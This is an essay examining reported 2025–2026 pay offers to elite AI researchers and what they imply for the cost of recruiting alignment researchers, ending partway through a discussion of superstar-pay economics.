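# What the 2025 bidding for AI researchers implies for the cost of recruiting alignment researchers

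## What is the argument from AI salaries to the cost of alignment research?

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on detecting when they do not. The British government, which opened a fund for such work in July 2025, described the aim as making AI behave as designed (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whatever goals they pursue. Both kinds of work require much the same training in mathematics, computing and machine learning (building programs that learn from data). One person can often do either, so employers in the two fields compete for the same people.

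Leading-edge capabilities research happens mostly inside frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies also employ alignment researchers, but alignment research outside them depends on safety funders, which are the foundations, funds and donors that pay for alignment and other AI safety research. One is Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Its AI safety programme began with $10 million and chose more than two dozen researchers for grants of up to $500,000, according to *Eric Schmidt's $10 Million Bet on A.I. Safety* (Observer, 2025). The British fund started with a little over £15 million, and its backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, governments and charities, so company money and outside money sometimes mix.

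In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and more than that in yearly pay (Nolan, 2025, *Meta's $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*). He added that none of his best people had accepted. Nolan also quoted an investor who had heard from several people Meta tried to recruit that offers started at $2 million a year.

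### The argument in four steps

From sums like these one can argue to a conclusion about alignment research:

1. In 2025, companies offered individual elite researchers $100 million or more.
2. So that is what exceptional research talent costs.
3. Safety funders cannot pay such prices.
4. So alignment research has to get its exceptional researchers some other way, for instance by creating them through human enhancement.

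Human enhancement here means raising people's cognitive ability by biological or technical means, chiefly embryo selection and gene editing.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from comparing the Schmidt programme's whole opening budget with a single $100 million offer, which is ten times as large. But the comparison leaves several assumptions unstated. Step 2 treats what a few companies offered a few people for one kind of work as the price that anybody would have to pay those people, or people like them, for another kind. Step 4 assumes that alignment research needs exceptional researchers, and that creating them would be affordable and quick enough to be useful. It also leaves out other ways of finding researchers, such as training more of them or offering prizes for results.

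### What a pay package contains

Step 1 relies on the phrase "$100 million offer", which is ambiguous because pay at AI companies is complicated. The relevant figure is total compensation, the sum of salary, bonuses and the value of share awards, which people state sometimes per year and sometimes for the whole contract. In large packages, shares usually make up most of the value. They vest over time, meaning that the employee gains ownership of them in instalments, usually over about four years and only while still employed.

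Suppose a hypothetical researcher signs a four-year contract with a salary of $400,000 a year, an annual bonus of $100,000, a signing bonus of $1 million, and shares worth $8 million when she signs, with a quarter vesting at the end of each year. The total is $11 million, or an average of $2.75 million a year. If the share price doesn't change, she receives $3.5 million in the first year and $2.5 million in each of the next three. If she leaves after two years at that price, she will have received $6 million and will forfeit $4 million in shares. If the share price doubles just after she signs and stays there, the contract is worth $19 million; if it halves, $7 million. If the company is private, she may also have to wait for its permission to sell her shares.

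Nine-figure offers, meaning those worth $100 million or more over their full term, can differ widely. Spread over four years, $100 million is $25 million a year. Altman described some of Meta's offers as a $100 million signing bonus with yearly pay above that, which would come to more than $500 million over the same four years. Vesting also makes these offers harder to compare with what a safety funder could offer. A foundation has no shares to award, so it would have to pay the whole sum in cash, but it also wouldn't need to tie the money to a share price that might collapse.

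### Who wants exceptional researchers, and why

The most direct proposal to attract people to alignment research with high pay predates the 2025 bidding. In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Colbourn (2023) suggested paying top mathematicians, programmers and scientists about $5 million each to spend a year on alignment as fellows of a prestigious programme. He was willing to go as high as $1 billion and to accept stints as short as three months. A panel of leading alignment researchers would name the people they wanted on a dream team, and the programme would approach those who were otherwise unlikely to join the field.

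Colbourn aimed so high because he thought an alignment solution might take few people to implement. It might need only a proof that a small group accepts and one AI system to apply it to, whereas a new energy source, even if a lone genius found it, would still need an enormous number of people to build and install it. He also thought the field was young enough for an outsider to learn quickly. On this view, the people alignment needs already exist, and the task is to get their attention. Colbourn wrote most of the piece in 2021 and 2022. By the time he published it, he had come to think that a worldwide halt to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) was more urgent. He had also asked around privately for an organisation to run the scheme and had not found one.

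Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, had already rejected the idea in *AGI Ruin*, in a passage that Colbourn quotes at length. Prizewinners in mathematics or programming have mostly proved themselves on problems where people soon learn whether an answer is right. Alignment offers few such checks, and Yudkowsky doubted that these people would know where the hard parts lie or could tell good work from bad. He thought the funders could not tell either. If he is right, a funder with unlimited money could still fail to buy what it wanted, because it would not recognise it. Colbourn answered that somebody should test this by trying. That seems fair, but somebody would still have to judge whether the fellows' work is any good, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky describes.

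Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares go further and doubt that anyone alive is up to the job. They think the alignment problem is solvable in principle, but in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people at today's level of intelligence cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely feels like a solution. They compare this to alchemists sincerely believing they were close to making gold. Chemistry could survive centuries of such mistakes, but they expect a mistake with an AI far more capable than people to be fatal. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalising and stop expecting things to work that do not. In another supplement, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they appeal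 to funders and biologists to take up the work of enhancing human intelligence, and add that smarter people might also lower the risk in other ways, such as through better treaties and institutions.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024) calls for many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. A standard deviation is a measure of spread, equal to 15 points on an IQ test, so seven would correspond to an IQ of 205, though the scale isn't meaningful that far out. On a normal curve, about one person in a billion is at least six standard deviations above the mean, and about one in a trillion is at least seven above. Among eight billion people, we would therefore expect about eight people above six standard deviations and probably none above seven. The threshold is more precise than "one or two steps beyond Einstein",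 but it is still Benson-Tilsen's judgement about how hard the philosophical problems are, given some decades to solve them, and isn't derived from a measurement of their difficulty.

This matters for the four-step argument because Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for enhancement without relying on salaries. If the necessary people do not exist, no company has bid for them and no funder can hire them, so the 2025 bidding is irrelevant. The argument from salaries needs a weaker premise, that the right people exist but other employers have hired them.

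Other writers deny that the field needs people of this kind. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is just as pessimistic about how much effort goes into alignment, but treats it as an ordinary, though hard, machine learning problem on which researchers can do real science as models improve. The essay argues that the field lacks a serious effort on the scale of the problem. In *Join our team*, MATS calls reducing risks from unaligned AI the world's most urgent and "talent-constrained" problem. Its programme finds talented people who already exist and trains them to enter the field.

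There are also more general reasons to doubt the importance of lone genius. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, argues that teams do the most important scientific work and that the companies' pursuit of stars obscures this. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes the assumption that alignment research is held back mainly by a lack of capability. The paper is about using AI systems to do the research, so it applies to human researchers only by analogy. The analogy is reasonably close, because if structural barriers hold the work back, a cleverer researcher will run into them too.

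### Three figures, and the step each one tests

The four-step argument slides between three quantities that can differ enormously.

The highest offers make the news, and they bear on step 1, the claim that companies offered nine figures. Testing that claim requires knowing who made each offer, how many years it covered, how much of it was in shares, and whether anyone signed. Altman, a rival employer, has described offers that he says his best people refused, and he had his own reasons to mention both the offers and the refusals.

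The going rate is what employers pay a typical qualified researcher for a given kind of job. It can be used to test step 2, the claim that the highest offers show what exceptional talent costs. The two sums in Nolan's report, $2 million a year and $100 million, differ by at least a factor of 50 if the larger covers a single year, and both concern one company's recruitment drive. If most of the strong researchers at frontier companies earn something near the lower sum, the highest offers are the price of a few particular people at a particular moment. The going rate may also differ between alignment jobs at companies, alignment jobs at nonprofits and capabilities jobs.

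Reservation pay is the lowest pay at which a particular person would accept a particular job, given their other offers. Step 3, the claim that safety funders cannot pay, depends on it. A researcher who earns $3 million a year at a company but would leave for alignment work at $600,000 has a reservation pay of $600,000 for that job, and a funder who offered her $3 million would pay five times what was needed. A colleague on the same salary who finds alignment tedious might want $10 million to switch, or might refuse any offer. If Altman's account is accurate, members of his own staff also required more than their current pay to move. They turned down more money than they could have been earning, presumably because they preferred the job they had or thought their company's shares would be worth more.

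A sense of mission can lower the minimum pay people will accept, and charities are not the only employers that can benefit. Fortune (2024) described a concern for safety as something that helps AI companies recruit, and suggested that it might also help government agencies, which cannot match private salaries.

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, the highest award in mathematics, in July 2026, so he belongs to the group that Colbourn wanted to approach. He then announced that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI, because he thought it the most important question of the time and a company laboratory the best place to pursue it, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. By September he had instead co-founded a nonprofit, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, as Jackson noted in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, an interview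 for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The institute's first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, a large safety funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and it plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. Step 3 depends on how many people of that calibre would choose similarly, and at what pay.

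The argument also depends on how much nonprofits are willing to spend. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million*, OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2016 when it paid one top researcher more than $1.9 million, and salaries and benefits made up over $7 million of the $11 million it spent in its first year. Charitable status did not rule out seven-figure pay then, though that is still far below nine-figure pay.

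None of the three pay figures is enough by itself to test step 4. Getting from "too expensive to hire" to "better to create" also requires knowing what creating researchers would cost, how likely it is to work, and how long the resulting children would take to grow up and learn the field. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who advocate the plan, write in *If Anyone Builds It* that enhanced researchers could not win a race against the AI companies. They say the plan makes sense only if governments first stop frontier development, which would give those researchers years or decades to work.

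## What did companies offer AI researchers in 2025, and what did they pay?

Meta started the bidding. Its newest model, Llama 4, had met a lukewarm reception, and in June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began contacting researchers himself to staff a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. 이's *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타* dates Meta's investment in the data company Scale AI to 12 June and the opening of the new lab to 30 June. Between those dates, news broke that eight OpenAI researchers were moving to Meta.

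Most of what the public knows about these offers and payments comes from unnamed sources or from rivals who were losing staff, so this section classifies figures by their sourcing. A figure is confirmed if a company or recipient has stated it openly or it appears in a legal filing, reported if journalists have attributed it to unnamed sources or given no source, and disputed if a named person with direct knowledge has denied it. No company or recipient appears to have confirmed any of the nine-figure sums that newspapers linked to individual researchers in the summer of 2025.

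### The $100 million signing bonus

Altman made his claim about Meta on *Uncapped*, his brother Jack's podcast. *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (Gerut, 2025) quotes him as saying the offers went to "a lot of people on our team".

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, at first seemed to partly agree. On 20 June he told CNBC that the market was setting a rate for talent unlike anything he had seen in 20 years as a technology executive (Barron's, *AI Developers for $100 Million?*). Six days later, at a staff meeting that leaked to The Verge, he accused Altman of being dishonest (Shibu, *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*, 2025). He did not deny that some offers were very high, but said they were limited to a small group of top leaders (The Decoder, *Meta CTO confirms massive offers for top AI executives*, 2025). Bort and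 Temkin, in *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (2025), likewise took him to mean that a few people in very senior roles might have had offers of that size.

On the day of that meeting, Lucas Beyer announced that he, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office, were leaving for Meta. He called the idea that they were getting $100 million each "fake news". A commenter suggested that Altman had given the number so that anyone with a smaller offer would feel cheated, and Beyer agreed that it was a brilliant move. His denial is good evidence about his own pay and fairly good evidence about his colleagues' pay, but he had no obvious way of knowing what Meta had offered everyone else.

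宁 (2026) reports in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta's offers were real, though Anthropic was competing for the same people. 宁 also reports that Meta replied that nobody had received a $100 million signing bonus and that the figure combined several kinds of pay. Meta had its own motive for playing the offers down, since it presumably didn't want every recruit to ask for $100 million.

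OpenAI later described Meta's offers more modestly than Altman had. The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* quotes an OpenAI blog post saying that the "eye-popping offers" went to "a handful of terrifically talented researchers", some with deadlines of only a few hours. That is close to what Bosworth conceded. So it seems likely that Meta offered a few people packages worth $100 million or more in total. Altman's stronger claim, that Meta offered many of his staff signing bonuses of that size, remains disputed.

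Such pay would have been highly unusual even at Meta. Its best-paid executive in 2024, chief operating officer Javier Olivan, received $25.5 million. Gerut found in the company's filings that no other top executive had earned $100 million in any of the previous three years.

### The packages with names attached

In the following weeks, journalists reported larger sums in more detail. Wired reported that Meta had hired people on packages worth as much as $300 million over four years. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called such statements false. Lutz (2025) adds in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* that some recruits could earn more than $100 million in their first year and that their shares often vested at once. She names no source for this, and Fortune used generative AI for the article's first draft, so it deserves less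 weight than the original reporting.

Ruoming Pang ran the Apple team that built the company's own AI models. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Meta had hired him for more than $200 million over several years. Part or all of that depended on his meeting specific milestones, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple*. The year-end review *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that the package exceeded the pay of every Apple leader except the chief executive, and that Apple chose not to make a counter-offer.

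The New York Times reported a deal of $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had dropped out of the University of Washington and had worked on a chatbot at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. As much as $100 million of it could be paid in the first year, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg*. Deitke's package is the clearest case of a nine-figure contract for a researcher who was not already a senior manager, so it is the best single piece of support for step 1 of the argument from salaries, although it is known only from press reports.

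The largest figure concerns Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered him a package that might have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Stone called this "inaccurate and ridiculous". 金融界's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) explains that even in the Journal's account, the $1.5 billion was a maximum that assumed the highest bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's shares. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta a few months later on terms that neither side disclosed, so his actual pay may or may not have been much lower than that offer.

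Meta kept recruiting from the same start-up and by April 2026 had hired five of its founding members, including Joshua Gross, the engineer who built the start-up's main product, according to Invezz's *Inside the great AI talent war draining startups, powering Big Tech's ambitions* (2026).

Some researchers turned Meta down, reportedly including Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google (Nolan, June 2025). We don't know what Meta offered them, so we can't infer much about the lowest pay they would have accepted.

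### Shares, cash and the money recruits left behind

Axios describes many of these packages as weighted heavily towards shares, while *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* stresses large cash bonuses and pay that recruits could use quickly. These descriptions are compatible because Meta's shares are publicly traded, so a recruit whose shares vest early can soon sell them.

The offers also compensated recruits for shares they gave up by leaving their old employer, so the headline sums overstate how much recruits gained. If a researcher gave up $60 million in unvested OpenAI shares to take a $100 million package at Meta, newspapers would report a $100 million offer, but she would gain $40 million by moving.

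Sums of that order are realistic for long-serving OpenAI staff. According to 宁, more than 600 of them sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a company-organised sale in October 2025, and 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each. That's an average of about $11 million per seller, with those 75 accounting for about a third of the total. The shares had built up over years, so this wasn't annual pay. But Meta was trying to hire from a company where dozens of employees could sell $30 million of shares without changing jobs.

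### Why the Scale AI deal does not belong on the list

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. The money bought a stake in a business that stayed independent, at a price that valued all of Scale at about $29 billion. Hiring Wang was certainly part of the plan, but some accounts wrongly treat the whole sum as the price of hiring him. His pay at Meta was separate.

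Other large deals also combine hiring with a purchase. 宁 counts at least six since 2024, with a combined value above $40 billion, in which a large company hired a start-up's leaders and paid the start-up for a technology licence or a stake. Google, for example, paid $2.7 billion for a licence to Character.AI's technology and rehired the start-up's two founders. Much of the money in such deals goes to the start-up's investors, so dividing the total by the number of people who moved would overstate their average pay.

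### The offers side by side

| Person or group | Sum | Term | Average per year | Form | Source and standing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A lot of people" at OpenAI | $100 million bonus, plus more than that in yearly pay | Not stated | Over $100 million, plus the bonus | Signing bonus and annual pay | Altman, quoted in Gerut; disputed by Meta | Altman said none of his best people had accepted |
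| Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai | $100 million each | Not stated | Unknown | Signing bonus | Several outlets, cited in Axios; disputed by Beyer | All three joined Meta, on other terms |
| Unnamed recruits to Meta's lab | Up to $300 million | 4 years | Up to $75 million | Shares and cash | Wired, cited in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*; disputed by Meta | Some joined, according to Wired |
| Ruoming Pang | Over $200 million | "Several years" | About $50 million if the term was 4 years | Dependent on milestones | Bloomberg, cited in Lutz; reported | Joined Meta; left for OpenAI after about seven months |
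| Matt Deitke | $250 million | 4 years | $62.5 million | Up to $100 million in the first year | New York Times, cited in Axios; reported | Joined Meta |
| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion | At least 6 years | Up to $250 million | Bonuses and shares | Wall Street Journal, cited in Axios; disputed by Meta | Refused; later joined on undisclosed terms; left in September 2026 |
| Noam Brown and Koray Kavukcuoglu | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nolan; reported | Meta failed to recruit them |
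| Scale AI | $14.3 billion | None | Not pay | Purchase of a 49% stake | 이; a company investment | Wang and some colleagues moved to Meta |

### What did everyone else earn?

The going rate was far lower, although the available figures measure different things.

The lowest figures are for base salaries. Public data on these often comes from visa filings, because American employers must state the wage when they sponsor certain foreign workers. Lutz gives maximum base salaries at Meta of $440,000 for research engineers and $480,000 for software engineers, and a range of $305,000 to $581,000 for research scientists, but she does not say where her numbers come from. She adds that bonuses and shares can bring total pay to two or three times base salary, which would put the best-paid research engineers at roughly $0.9 million to $1.3 million a year. According to Meta's company filings, a firmer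 source, the median employee across all jobs received $417,400 in total compensation in 2024.

About 4,000 OpenAI employees received shares worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025, the Wall Street Journal calculated from financial documents, according to Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*. That was 34 times the average at comparable technology companies in the year before they went public. The figure excludes salary and covers managers and other staff as well as researchers. It is also a mean, so a few very large awards could raise it substantially. If 100 people had received $20 million each, for example, the average for the other 3,900 would have been about $1 million.

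The Financial Times gave a range of $3 million to $7 million a year for senior researchers. Nolan noted rumours that top researchers at OpenAI earned more than $10 million.

Deitke's reported $62.5 million a year is about 9 to 21 times the pay of a senior researcher and over 40 times the average OpenAI share award. Such offers were probably rare. Aaron Sines, who recruits AI staff for Razoroo, estimated that only 1,000 to 2,000 people in the world could both develop a large foundation model (a general-purpose model that other products build on) and put it into use. Zuckerberg was planning a team of about 50. Even if he had offered all of them nine-figure packages, which nobody claims, they would have been only 2.5% to 5% of the people in Sines's estimate.

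I don't think the record supports defending step 2 of the argument by saying that those 50 are exceptional and the researchers on $5 million are merely very good. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had each wanted Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai within about a year, and if Beyer is right, these researchers moved for less than $100 million. Pay also depends on when someone moves and who is bidding, so it is a noisy measure of ability.

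High pay predates Meta's campaign. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a New York Times estimate that staff at DeepMind cost about $345,000 each in 2014, the year Google bought it. By 2017 top pay in the field had reached $500,000, and by about 2023 top software engineers could get more than $700,000. Pay had been rising for a decade before 2025, when a few offers went far beyond the going rate. Census data on researchers' earnings show the longer rise more broadly.

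### What rivals paid to keep their staff

OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff that he felt as though someone had broken into their home and stolen something. He said the company was reworking its pay, and that he, Altman and other leaders were talking around the clock to people with offers from Meta.

Nolan cites a Reuters report that, before Meta's campaign, OpenAI had offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and share packages above $20 million, to stop them joining Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI responded to the 2025 bidding by letting new employees' shares vest sooner and paying retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

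Google DeepMind reportedly used noncompete contracts instead, which barred some of its researchers from joining a competitor for six to twelve months after leaving but paid their full salary during that time. Anthropic reportedly refused in public to match Meta's pay, yet it grew faster than any of its main rivals.

The known counter-offers were mostly in seven or eight figures, well below the sums newspapers reported Meta was offering. This is some evidence that keeping a researcher cost much less than poaching one. But the two prices aren't strictly comparable, because an OpenAI employee with a retention bonus also kept her existing shares, which might have been worth far more than the bonus.

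### Who stayed, and where prices went in 2026

Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that at least three researchers resigned from Meta's new lab within two months, and that two of them returned to OpenAI after less than a month.

Pang stayed at Meta for about seven months. OpenAI pursued him for several of those months and hired him early in 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*, which cites The Information. How much of the $200 million he collected is not publicly known. If Meta had spread it evenly over four years, he would have earned about $29 million in seven months. The actual amount could be higher if he received a signing bonus or lower if he missed milestones. Some contracts with large bonuses also require people who leave early to repay part of them.

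Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch announced his departure in September 2026, after waiting for Meta to launch its new Muse models and assistant. He went to Anthropic to work on making models train and run more efficiently, according to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026). So two of the three researchers with the largest individually reported offers had left Meta by then.

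By this time Meta was making counter-offers of its own. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta's self-inflicted resignation-wave* draws on conversations with seven senior engineers whom Meta offered extra shares to stay after they resigned. The grants ranged from $400,000 to more than $1 million over three years, or a few hundred thousand dollars a year on top of existing pay. Those above $1 million all went to people with offers from Anthropic or OpenAI. The recipients were engineers, not star researchers, but the grants give a sense of ordinary competition between the companies.

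Researchers kept moving between companies in 2026. In June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. In August, its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues to found a start-up. Current and former staff told Nolan (2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*) that Meta and Microsoft were making "cash-heavy offers", while OpenAI and Anthropic attracted recruits with shares they expected to rise when the companies went public. Nolan gives no sums. Some 2026 offers may well have reached nine figures, but there is no public series of packages for named researchers like the one from summer 2025, so we can't tell whether the top offers rose or fell.

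The evidence on shares is much better. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and its registration statement valued the outstanding share options of employees and other holders at $98.2 billion as of 30 June, after subtracting what the holders would pay to exercise them. About half of that had vested. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so if they held all the options in equal shares, each would have about $104 million. The real distribution is surely very uneven, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* points out that the filing does not reveal how many people hold that much. Still, some early employees have probably become worth nine figures without ever receiving a nine-figure offer, because they took ordinary start-up options, at an average price of $2.89 a share, and the company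 grew.

The same filing allows a rough check on more recent awards. Anthropic had $23.7 billion of expense still to record for restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest later. That averages about $4.5 million for each of the 5,300 people it employed in September 2026, to be recorded over an average of roughly two years. The figure covers every kind of job and again doesn't show how the awards were distributed. But it is based on a company filing rather than claims from a recruiter or a rival, and it suggests that seven-figure yearly pay had become normal at Anthropic, for alignment and capabilities staff alike.

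Pay was lower in China, where elite AI specialists could earn up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Even this figure, from the top of the Chinese market, is below the Financial Times range for senior researchers.

### Did Meta lose as many researchers as it hired?

宁 reports that Meta hired 778 research scientists in the twelve months before August 2026 and lost 785. If so, the industry's most expensive recruitment drive did not increase the number of research scientists at Meta.

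The numbers come from People in AI, a firm that analyses LinkedIn profiles. It uses keyword searches and what people write about themselves to decide who counts as a research scientist, and it warns that the results aren't an audited census. A difference of seven is far too small to mean anything with data of this kind, so the most we can conclude is that the numbers are about equal.

Other firms' counts are quite different. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 technical staff at ten AI companies, found that three people joined Meta in 2025 for every one who left, as Nolan reported. The ratio was 5.7 to one at OpenAI and 22 to one at Anthropic. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that two engineers joined Meta for each one who left in the year to August 2025, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025).

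These results don't necessarily conflict. Zeki and SignalFire included engineers, whereas People in AI counted only research scientists and covered a period that runs well into 2026, when several of the prominent departures happened. Meta could have gained engineers throughout while its number of research scientists stayed flat. One of the firms may also be wrong.

Even if the claim is right, it is weak evidence about the nine-figure recruits. *People in AI* puts Meta's annual loss of research scientists at about 19%, which implies that the 785 who left came from a pool of roughly 4,100. The planned superintelligence team was about 50 people, so nearly all of those who left must have been paid much closer to the going rate. We also can't tell from arrivals and departures how many more people would have left if Meta had paid less.

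## Why would a company pay nine figures for one researcher?

The most an employer can sensibly pay a researcher is her marginal value, meaning what it gains by having one more researcher with all else unchanged. It rarely has to pay that much, because it only has to beat her next-best option, which could be another company's offer, her current job or one she would enjoy more. So a nine-figure offer depends both on what the bidder hopes to gain and on what somebody else would pay. The cost of recruiting alignment researchers likewise depends on how much of that gain a safety funder would share and how much of that competition it would face.

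### Small improvements on very large computers

Meta (2026) reported capital expenditures of $72.2 billion for 2025, which paid for data centres and other long-lasting assets. Suppose a researcher found a better way to train models that raised the yield of that spending by 0.2%, so that Meta got as much from its equipment as if it had spent 0.2% more. She would be worth about $144 million a year to Meta. With the same skill, she would be worth $10,000 to a nonprofit that spends $5 million a year on computing, because Meta's budget is more than 14,000 times as large.

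The example simplifies a lot. Meta's capital spending supports its advertising business as well as its AI lab, and if only half of it went to AI, the researcher's value would fall to $72 million. The equipment also lasts for years, so a year's purchases overstate a year's use. Meta recorded $18.6 billion of depreciation and amortisation in 2025, a rough measure of how much its assets wore out, and 0.2% of that is only $37 million. The calculation also assumes that Meta's last dollar of spending brings in exactly a dollar of value. The 0.2% itself is invented, because nobody outside Meta, and perhaps nobody inside it, can measure what one researcher adds.

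Still, a researcher would need to make only a small improvement to justify a very large package. The $62.5 million a year that newspapers reported for Matt Deitke equals about 0.09% of Meta's capital spending, or 0.34% of its depreciation. The same percentage improvement would be worth more in 2026, when Meta expected to spend $115 billion to $135 billion on capital.

Andrew Ng, who led a team scaling up AI a decade earlier, makes a similar argument in *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M*. A typical software start-up might spend 70–80% of its money on salaries, so it has to control them carefully. Salaries are a small part of the cost of training large AI models because the equipment is so expensive, and Ng asks why a company buying tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips wouldn't spend a tenth as much on people. He gives the example of Netflix, which can pay its 14,000 employees above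 the market rate because it spends $18 billion a year on content, and contrasts it with Foxconn, a manufacturer that has to limit what it pays each of its more than a million employees.

All this assumes that computing power complements skill, so that a researcher's value grows in step with the computing budget. The evidence on that is mixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Zero means not at all, and anything above one means fairly easily. With all research computing power as the input, the estimate is 2.58, which suggests that a company short of researchers could make up for much of the shortage with more chips. At that elasticity, in the simplest model of this kind, a 10% larger computing budget would raise the value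 of one more researcher by less than 4%. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input instead, the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in combination. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says only that computing power for experiments "could be" a strong complement to research labour.

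Even if they are strong complements, a company that can afford $100 million for a researcher has no reason to pay it if it can get the same skill for less. Meta could afford $100 million for an office chair, but it doesn't have to pay that because somebody will sell it one for $300. To explain the offers, we also need to know why nobody sells the researcher's skill for less.

### How small differences in talent become large differences in pay

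In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen argued that when technology enlarges a market, the best performers can serve much more of it, and the gap between their incomes and everyone else's grows. The economist Robert H. Frank gives the example of opera, where fans can now hear faithful recordings at home or watch the Metropolitan Opera in a cinema, while local companies have been closing. A singer who is slightly better than her rivals can therefore win most of the audience.

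The effect also requires talent to be indivisible. Autor (2026) argues in *Superstars & Mediocrities*, a lecture at MIT, that an employer can't combine many workers into one "super-worker", so pay need not be proportional to skill. This is clearly true of sopranos but less clearly true of researchers, who work in teams. If several good researchers can do what one star does, companies have less reason to bid for the star.

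The best-known formal model of this kind concerns chief executives. In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), Gabaix and Landier assume that an executive's talent raises a company's value by a percentage, so the same talent is worth more at a larger company. In a version with two companies and two researchers, each researcher raises the value of whatever they work on, Ana by 1.1% and Ben by 1%.

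| | Gain from hiring Ana | Gain from hiring Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Company with $100 billion at stake | $1.1 billion | $1 billion |
| Company with $10 billion at stake | $110 million | $100 million |

Ana and Ben together add $1.2 billion if Ana works at the larger company and Ben at the smaller, but $1.11 billion if they swap. Competition tends to produce the first arrangement, which adds $90 million more, because the larger company can always outbid the smaller one for Ana.

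Now suppose plenty of people are as good as Ben, so either company can hire one for $1 million. The smaller company would gain $10 million more from Ana than from Ben, so it would pay her up to $11 million. The larger company would pay up to $101 million, but it only has to offer slightly more than $11 million to hire her. Ana therefore earns about 11 times as much as Ben, although she is only a tenth better.

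If the smaller company then grows until it also has $100 billion at stake, it too will pay up to $101 million, and Ana's pay rises to nine figures even though neither she nor Ben has changed. Her pay rises because a second very rich company is now bidding for her, and by 2025 the AI industry had several such companies.

Gabaix and Landier's full model has a whole ranking of companies and executives. They estimated that if the 250th-largest American company could replace its chief executive with the best one for a year at no extra cost, its value would rise by just 0.016%, or about $4 million for a company worth $25 billion. Yet the best executive earns over 500% more than the 250th, because he runs a much larger company. With their preferred numbers, pay follows roughly

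pay ∝ (size of a typical large company)^(2/3) × (size of own company)^(1/3).

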